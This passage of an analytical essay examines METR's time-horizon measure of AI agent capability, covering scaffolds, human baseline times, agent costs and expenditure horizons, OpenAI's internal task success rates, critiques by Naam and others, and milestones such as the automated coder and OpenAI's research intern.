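| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code and ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex and Triframe | 14.5% |

The researcher wondered whether Claude Code needed more tokens and raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.

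Some failures came from features of the scaffolds. In one run with Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, but submitted it anyway instead of going back. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Both scaffolds are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

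The comparison has limits. The researcher thought that small changes to the prompts might help moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do better in Codex, though probably by less than a factor of two. Preliminary results also suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe. A time horizon therefore describes a model and scaffold together, even if changing the scaffold usually changes it little.

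This result is consistent with the Bun port. METR chooses tasks that are hard to divide, so we wouldn't expect subagents to help much with them. The scaffolds in METR's test were also general-purpose, while Sumner designed about 50 workflows for one project and kept adjusting them.

### What makes a task easy to split

Relay and the Bun port both gave programming work to people or agents who could not hold the whole project in mind. Their results differed partly because today's models are far more capable than a hurried volunteer, but the projects also differed in how much a worker had to know. An agent translating a Bun file had a translation guide and the original file, which specified exactly what the new one should do, while a Relay player had to work out a stranger's half-finished idea.

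Splitting also works better when errors show up quickly. The Rust compiler rejects a bad piece within minutes, and a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi usually loses the vote. Participants in Ought's last experiments had only each other's opinions to go by, and they disagreed. Voting can replace a test when each piece has one right answer and the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. It is much less useful for something like a paragraph of an essay, which people can write well in many ways.

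Someone also has to know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the moves and the strategy, and Sumner divided up the Bun port after a long discussion of the whole codebase. An agent that can do every piece can't necessarily plan the division, or notice halfway through that the plan is wrong. Ngo's definition requires a system to do the whole job, so a 1-hour AGI that depends on a person to divide up a year's work isn't yet a 1-year AGI. If agents learn to divide up the work themselves, the gap between those two levels will shrink for projects like the Bun port, which have a complete specification and good tests.

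It would shrink much less for the lidar research that Byrnes described. The next worker on that project would need the concepts that the last one had built up over several weeks, and these may not fit into notes. No test like compiling code can catch a bad concept within an hour, so the researcher may not discover it until the design fails. The work also can't be divided up in advance, because nobody knows what the pieces are until the research is well under way.

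## Whose time counts, and what about speed and cost?

An eight-hour task in METR's suite takes about eight hours for someone who is skilled in the field but new to the project. An engineer who knows the code well might need only one hour, and someone from another field might never finish. METR leaves the agent's running time and cost out of the horizon, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may be faster and cheaper than a person doing the same job, or it may cost more than that person's wages.

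### The people behind the human times

METR times contractors on its longer tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues had them work in the same computing environment as the agents, and recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. METR timed its own employees on the tasks that take less than a minute.

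David Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained the choice of testers on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said METR wanted people who might plausibly do the work for a living. It could have timed people picked at random, but they would never do such tasks in real life, so we would learn little from their times.

He also explained that METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times so that people who take many times longer than others don't dominate the result. If three testers need 2, 2 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 6.7 hours and the geometric mean is 4.

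Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that timing only people who can do a task hides how hard it is. Someone who knows how to multiply 67 by 34 by hand needs a couple of minutes, and someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need about as long. The two tasks would have the same length on METR's scale, although far fewer people can solve the equation.

Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Other benchmarks already measure whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and models do very well on them while still failing at everyday jobs with many steps. He hoped the time an expert needs would come closer to measuring the number of actions in a task, though he called this speculative. Byrnes had raised the same issue about Ngo's scale with his example of a chess grandmaster.

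Some of METR's tasks don't fit this aim well. In one, the agent has to break a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. To do this, it has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Published attacks exist, but the solver has to know which one to use and how to adapt it. Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. He also thought METR had estimated the task's length without a successful human attempt.

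### Insiders are faster

People who know a project well can be much faster than METR's contractors. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both contractors and the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A maintainer remembers past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

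METR also gave the five issues to three AI models. The models' results fitted the curve from METR's other tasks when the length of each issue was based on the contractors' times, but were worse than the curve predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. If the same ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held more widely, a four-hour horizon would correspond to between 13 and 48 minutes of an insider's work.

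Five issues are a very small sample. The gap is probably smaller on METR's ordinary tasks, because METR designs them to need little background knowledge. But most employees work on projects they already know, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues think their testers are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the tasks look shorter.

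Whose time is counted can also change the doubling time. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code would take to fix each bug. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from these estimates and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They also found that the estimates for the easiest bugs were too low compared with the times METR's contractors took, which makes weak models look weaker than they are and the trend look steeper.

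METR estimates the length of many long tasks instead of timing people on them, probably in part because timing people is expensive. Having three people each spend four weeks on one task would cost $72,000 at $150 an hour. Their 480 hours would be nearly a fifth of the total hours for METR's first suite.

### How fast are the agents?

METR's reported speed advantage for agents covers only the tasks they complete. We can't infer from it how long they spend on the tasks they fail, and an agent that runs for hours before submitting a wrong answer has used up time that the user needed.

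Some work also has to wait for machines, because however fast an agent writes code, it can't learn whether an idea works until the experiment has finished. In July 2026 METR (2026) published a test in which agents ran experiments on graphics processors (GPUs) to try to speed up the training of a small language model. A single run could last five days. When METR increased the number of GPUs from eight to 32 and let the agents run several experiments at once, the agents spent less time waiting and used up their budget for model calls about twice as fast.

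OpenAI measures how long its agents run, not how long their tasks would take a person. It counts eight hours of continuous running as one "agent workday", according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as many as in May. That is about 46 hours of running time a day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. At peak times, two-thirds of researchers ran at least four.

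An agent that watches a training run overnight could add a whole workday to these 46 hours while replacing only a few glances at a screen, so the figure does not represent 46 hours of human work.

### Equal time: RE-Bench

Ngo left the AI's computing budget out of his definition because he expected it to rarely matter. According to METR, the budget hardly matters if an agent stops improving long before it costs as much as a person's wages. If the agent is still improving at that point, its measured ability depends on how much the tester is willing to spend.

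In 2024, METR tested agents and people on equal time budgets with RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored higher than the human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored higher when each had 32 hours. The agents made quick progress and then levelled off, while the people kept finding improvements.

RE-Bench is closer to Ngo's definition than METR's time horizon, because it compares the quality of work after a fixed time. On these problems, the agents of 2024 met the 2-hour standard but not the 32-hour one.

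When Kwa and colleagues added RE-Bench to their suite, they counted an agent as passing if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025 the leading models usually scored below that level. A year later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that it should pass a typical eight-hour task more than half the time. This is indirect evidence about RE-Bench, because METR fits the horizon to the whole suite, and it doesn't show whether people or agents would score higher after 32 hours.

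In July 2026, METR still considered the 2024 pattern a good description of agents. It also cited PaperBench, a 2025 test based on research papers, in which agents were again ahead of humans on small time budgets and behind on large ones.

### What does an hour of AI work cost?

Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of their agents' runs with the wages of a software engineer at Google, which they put at $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a person for the same task. They concluded that much more could be spent on each run while still costing less than a person.

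Developers have since used some of that room. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) asks whether agents' horizons are growing partly because each run uses more computation. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of a run on a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the time a human needs for that task. If a task that takes a human two hours costs $20 for the agent to attempt, the hourly cost is $10.

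Ord could not use METR's total spending to answer his question, because METR keeps running an agent until its performance levels off and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how each agent's horizon grows with the amount spent per task. Each agent has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, cost rises proportionally faster than the horizon.

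| | Hourly cost at a cheap point on the curve | Hourly cost at or near the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | about $120 | about $120 |

GPT-5 cost about $10 per attempt on 45-minute tasks but about $240 on two-hour tasks, which are only 2.7 times as long. On the longest tasks it could handle, o3 cost almost three times as much as an engineer and still failed half the time.

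Agents on the chart with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects growing spending. If so, an agent that can do week-long tasks may be too expensive for employers to use on them until prices fall.

The evidence is thin, as Ord acknowledged. His data covered only a few models, and he did not plot cost against release date. He showed that cost rises with horizon and inferred from this that it rises over time. METR had also only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, it would be about as expensive as a person on tasks at its limit.

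Ord's result is compatible with the earlier one from Kwa and colleagues. They counted every successful run, including short tasks that an agent finishes cheaply, and their agents used relatively little computation. Ord looked at the limit of what an agent could do, where extra spending achieves least.

OpenAI has published what its own researchers spend on agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the figures for October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* those for September, and Fortune (2026) those for August:

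| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

An AI researcher on $300,000 a year earns about $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median OpenAI researcher therefore used agents worth twice that amount in October. The figure overstates OpenAI's expense if the company spends less to run its models than it charges customers.

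These totals are not hourly costs in Ord's sense, because OpenAI does not report how many hours of human work the agents did for the money. The rise since August could come from more expensive runs, more runs, or both. The growth in agent workdays suggests much of the rise comes from researchers running more agents for longer.

We also can't conclude that the work was worth the price. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. That is a strong preference, but the question was hypothetical, and the employees' own company sells the tool.

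### One eight-hour task

Suppose a company has a task that would take a contractor eight hours and cost $1,149 at the Google wage. The company could instead give the task to an agent with an eight-hour horizon. Assume the agent works four times as fast as a person, an engineer needs an hour to check the result, and the contractor does the whole task if the agent has failed.

The agent finishes in two hours, and checking its work takes another hour. In half of cases, the work is done after those three hours. In the other half, the contractor needs another eight hours, for a total of 11. The average is seven hours, only one hour less than without the agent.

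The price depends on the cost of a run. For that cost, the table uses a tenth of the human wage, from Kwa and colleagues, and two of the hourly costs that Ord found for agents at their limits. Those agents had horizons of about two hours or less, so their costs only illustrate the possible range for a longer task.

| Who does the task | Price of one run | Average total price | Average time until the work is done |
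|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | – | $1,149 | 8 hours |
| Agent at a tenth of the wage | $115 | $833 | 7 hours |
| Agent at $120 per human hour | $960 | $1,678 | 7 hours |
| Agent at $350 per human hour | $2,800 | $3,518 | 7 hours |
| Insider, 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractor | – | $64–$230 | 27–96 minutes |

In general, the agent saves money if

price of the run + price of the check < p × price of the human work

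where p is the agent's success rate. Here, the run has to cost less than $431, or three-eighths of the contractor's price. At an 80% success rate it could cost up to $775.

The insider is cheaper and faster than any of these agents, even on the same wage. The comparison overstates the insider's advantage if the task needs little background knowledge, and insiders may have no time to spare. But a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know who would otherwise do the task, and METR assumes an outsider would when it calculates its horizon.

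### Horizons at equal cost

A definition of AGI could include cost by asking how much money an agent can spend before a person would make more progress with the same budget. METR calls this amount the agent's *expenditure horizon*. To find it, METR plots progress against money spent for both agents and people, and looks for the point where the two curves cross.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

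To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. Together these records had made training 9.8% faster and taken about 140 hours of work. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were too low for those six records. The result was roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

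Six AI models then started from a March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for model calls and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% with $10,000.

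An agent's ability to beat a person with $1,000 does not mean that ten runs of $1,000 will beat a person with $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once an agent has found the easy ones, a second run mostly finds them again. The agents in this test spent much of their effort adjusting settings, and the competition's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up.

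Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up used them inefficiently. The human curve leaves out GPU costs, which were small for the two contributors, at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the expenditure horizons much, because the agents' progress had already levelled off.

The results depend far more on the estimated price of human work:

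| Assumed price of a 1% improvement by people | Expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human price tenfold makes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times longer, and the two models reverse order at the lowest price. Whose time counts therefore matters even more here than in METR's usual measure, where doubling every human time only doubles the horizon.

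Dividing an expenditure horizon by an hourly rate converts it back into human time. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of work. But the agent may not be able to do a typical 22-hour task, because the comparison covers one optimisation problem that people had already worked on for two years. The method also requires a numerical score and fairly steady progress, so it would not suit a task such as founding a company, which can show no progress for months and then succeed.

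A simpler rule could keep METR's tasks but stop each run once it has cost as much as paying a person to do the task. On Ord's figures, this would hardly change the horizons of Grok 4 or GPT-5, but it would shorten o3's, because o3 cost more than a person at its limit. Agents that complete long tasks only through heavy spending would rank lower, and some would later move up as prices fell, even if the model hadn't changed.

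Equal-cost comparisons also measure the agent against the person, although many people work with agents. METR would like to measure people and agents working together too, but doing so reliably would require experiments with and without AI help, which are hard to organise.

The expenditure horizon exists only while extra money helps people more than it helps agents. If an agent stayed ahead at every budget, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR would then compare the price of each 1% improvement directly.

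## Does a long horizon in software mean a long horizon elsewhere?

An agent whose horizon is growing in software is probably improving in other fields too, but we can't infer from its software horizon how long a task it can do elsewhere. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, so an agent that can do two-day software tasks but only ten-minute tasks in most other fields is far from being a 2-day AGI.

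If two fields grow at the same rate, a gap in level is equivalent to a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon in software and a 10-minute horizon in some other field. The software horizon is 96 times as long, a gap of about 6.6 doublings. If the other field's horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours in a little over two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will take almost four years.

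The two fields may not grow at the same rate, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023:

- METR's 50% horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

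Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each one predicted the later ones. Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Epoch AI found no speedup on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

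The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that there may have been no speed-up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. WeirdML is also a coding test, so the speed-up may depend on both the field and how closely a test resembles the training.

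### Messier tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic and points out that METR's own paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring. METR's time-horizon page likewise describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, which often involves dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

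METR's agents did worse on the messier tasks in its first suite, and METR's curve lets us translate a lower success rate into a shorter horizon. Suppose an agent passes half of all two-hour tasks with clear instructions, but only a quarter of messy tasks of the same length. The difference in log-odds is ln 3, or about 1.1. If each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, the agent's horizon on messy tasks is

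2 hours ÷ 2^(1.1/0.6) ≈ 34 minutes

If the difference in log-odds stays constant as models improve, both horizons double at the same rate. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon for messy tasks is then always about seven months behind. But messiness might do more harm on longer tasks, because an agent that misunderstands a vague request has more time to build on the mistake. The success rate on messy tasks would then fall faster with length, and the delay would grow as horizons lengthened.

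### Tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers the abilities that matter for automating AI research. Some of that research, such as choosing a direction, requires judgment, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was good.

Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

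Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is competence rather than whether METR would want to use the design.

These results can't be added to METR's chart, because grades such as "borderline above the bar" aren't measured in hours and so don't give a doubling time. We can tell that models improved at designing evaluations within a year, but not whether they improved as fast as they did in software. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short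 on open-ended work.

METR (2026) had also included a test of conceptual reasoning in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of rated arguments. Ratings are a weaker standard than a scoring program, because a model that disagrees with the raters loses marks even if it has noticed something they missed.

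OpenAI's researchers report a similar weakness in judgment in AI agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* summarises interviews and surveys in which they said people are still better at picking promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

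### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its staff had given to agents. The staff chose these tasks because they needed the work done, so the tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in METR's suite.

The table shows the rates for two ranges of task length. The last two columns are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to the two rates in each row, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the ranges).

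| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the implied 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. Agents improved so much on the longer tasks that the curve became flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. Two rates are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The figures illustrate how the two horizons can grow at different speeds but are poor estimates of either.

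Success also depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

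The figures come from the Russian report and from TechRadar, which adds that agents did considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them.

In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on 4–8 hour tasks than on 2–4 hour tasks, but the gap between the kinds of work with the highest and lowest success rates is 54 points. On the October curve, a gap that large would require a roughly 40-fold difference in task length. Some of the gap may be due to length, since OpenAI's serving code may involve longer tasks than its monitoring does. But monitoring is also a good example of work that takes people a long time without being hard, because they spend most of that time waiting for something to happen.

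These tables are harder to interpret than METR's results because METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI estimated success on whatever tasks its staff chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they gave agents harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

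It is also unclear how much work people still have to do after a task is counted as a success. TechRadar describes the 46% as tasks that agents completed without human intervention, but it also reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A company that counts such work as a success will get a higher rate than one that waits to see whether anyone had to redo it.

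### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that charts based on METR's horizons badly mislead people about current AI and its rate of progress. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The chart behind the Google figure, which Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period.

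To estimate a comparable benchmark horizon for models that METR had not measured, he used a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the rule implies a doubling about every four months. The resulting horizons were roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were more than 100 times too long.

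Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure in the agents' favour. The rates that OpenAI published count some failures that may not be the agent's fault, so he allowed for two causes:

- Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous tasks or tasks that nobody could solve.
- The tools that agents use sometimes fail.

The 16 minutes already include these allowances, and the unadjusted figure is lower. (The rough curve above also gives 16 minutes, but without any allowance, so the agreement is partly luck.)

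The 80% horizon depends heavily on the size of such allowances. If 10% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the October rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam says that none of his overall conclusions change much with the size of the allowance, and at 26 minutes the gap would still be about 20-fold.

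The gap also shows up without any estimate of an 80% horizon. If the benchmark extrapolation held for OpenAI's work, agents would succeed on 80% of nine-hour tasks. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which should be easier.

Part of the gap may arise because METR's contractors take longer than people who know a project well. If OpenAI's lengths describe how long its own researchers would need, a one-hour task at OpenAI is harder than a one-hour task in METR's suite. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold difference but argues that the gaps are larger than that. However, a tenfold difference would leave only a three- to fourfold gap, which messy instructions could plausibly explain. In the invented example above, messiness alone made the horizon 3.6 times shorter.

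Naam's figures show that anyone applying a benchmark horizon to work inside an AI company may have to divide it by 30 or more at an 80% success rate. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and he says its results may be "narrowly correct". His figures come from AI research, where developers presumably have a strong incentive to make agents work well.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark charts would predict. Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its size. At four months per doubling, a constant 33-fold gap would delay every milestone by only about 20 months, but a growing gap would delay later milestones by more than earlier ones.

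The evidence for a growing gap is weaker. It covers four months at OpenAI, whose staff may have changed which tasks they delegated, and an 80% horizon is sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. None of the kinds of work in the table averaged 80% success. If agents fail a fixed share of tasks for reasons such as unclear requests, the 80% horizon can stay short while the agents become much better at long tasks. This still limits anyone who needs reliable results, but the limitation could end quickly if developers fixed the causes of those failures.

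METR would agree with much of Naam's case, since its page already warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. Newsroom America reports disagreement over how to interpret the gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's tasks. The commentator Richard Hanania sided with Naam in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, using Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench as evidence that very capable AI would arrive soon.

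### Do hours measure capability?

A more radical objection is that no measure of AI capability has a meaningful scale. On this view, we can say one model is better than another but not by how much, so it makes no sense to ask whether capability is growing exponentially.

Temperature is measured on such a scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so we can compare how fast the weather warms in different weeks. Test scores don't have equal steps like this. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better, and learning enough to get two more marks might take a week or a year.

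The ECI has a similar problem. Its formula assumes that a model's chance of success follows a logistic curve, and the distances between models depend on that assumption. Another curve might fit the same test results about as well and rank the models in almost the same order, but put different distances between them. The steady rise of 14 points a year is therefore partly a result of how Epoch AI built the index.

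Hours are a real unit, so time horizons seem to avoid this problem. Zero hours means no time, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task whichever formula we use. But it would be odd to treat capability as proportional to the horizon. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

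One explanation is that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor. A model that improves by equal steps would then have an exponentially growing horizon, and METR's exponential chart would reflect how people's working time grows with difficulty as well as how fast AI is improving. The same results would look like steady progress if we plotted the logarithm of the horizon.

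I don't think the data can tell us which description is right, and for many purposes it doesn't matter.

METR's data fit both descriptions, which differ only in what we choose to call capability. A horizon still has a definite meaning for tasks, because we can check whether agents complete half of all week-long software tasks by a predicted date without any scale of capability. We have no similar way to check that an agent with twice the horizon is twice as capable. Employers pay for work by the hour, so someone might define capability as the wage value of the longest job an agent can do. Capability would then grow exponentially by definition, but an agent's value also depends on how many jobs of each length there are and how often its work needs checking.

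Hours are least reliable as a unit when we compare fields. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error doesn't cancel out if, for example, strong testers timed the software tasks and weak testers timed the legal tasks. If the errors in the two fields ran in opposite directions, an agent that was equally good at both would appear to have a horizon about five times longer in one field than in the other. Such errors are too small to explain differences of several orders of magnitude, like those that METR expects across the economy.

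## Which milestones have been defined by task length?

Researchers and companies still use task length to mark milestones in AI progress, even though comparing hours across fields is risky. Some of these milestones include a task length in their definition. For the rest, forecasters add a task length to predict when the milestone will arrive.

### METR's one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted a threshold for AI that could produce large economic value, or do catastrophic harm, on its own. They chose a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, on software and research tasks.

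One of their two reasons is the kind of work that Ngo had placed at the 1-month level, such as founding a startup. This only weakly supports METR's threshold, because Ngo's level covers most cognitive tasks. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that their forecast isn't about 1-month AGI. They add that a system with a one-month horizon in software might still be quite general, since AI abilities in different fields have tended to rise together.

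Their other reason is that new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, once they know how the company works. An AI that can handle month-long tasks could perhaps learn the same things and then do work that depends on them. But the source they cite says this learning period lasts from a few weeks to more than a year, so the same argument could support a threshold several times longer.

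Whether an AI has reached the threshold also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer, and plausibly well over 100 times longer, on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 times that is 240 hours, well over a month of full-time work. The success rates OpenAI reported in October 2026 for its researchers' own tasks imply a horizon of only about two hours.

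### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project includes a milestone called the *automated coder* in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this milestone as the full automation of coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a more practical test, which is met when a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

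This definition doesn't include a task length, so the forecasters have to guess what time horizon an AI would need to meet it, and then estimate when AI will reach that horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's 80% horizon was little more than an hour on METR's tasks.

Even the lower figure is more demanding than METR's one-month threshold. A working year has about 2,000 hours, 12 times as many as a working month. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's first results, an AI with an 80% horizon of one year has a 50% horizon of about five years. That is 60 times METR's threshold, or nearly six doublings.

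The test in the definition resembles a question in OpenAI's staff survey, where the median answer was to give up 40% of the team to keep the agents for three months. A company with an automated coder would permanently give up all of its software engineers to keep it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or how many of the tasks must be that long.

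OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence:

- In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation.
- Researchers who run experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions.
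- From January to July, agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, across several ranges of task length.

The first three show that researchers use agents a great deal, but not that the agents can do a task of a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as research output, although the figure measures running time. eWeek more carefully interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, which may explain some of the extra experiments.

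The success rates are the most relevant evidence. OpenAI calculated them by having an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and grouping the rest by the estimated time a person would need. Over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of 4–8 hour tasks on their own. If success keeps falling with task length at the rate implied by OpenAI's figures, agents would complete about one in six tasks that take a person three working days. This is consistent with the September announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern involves working under human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

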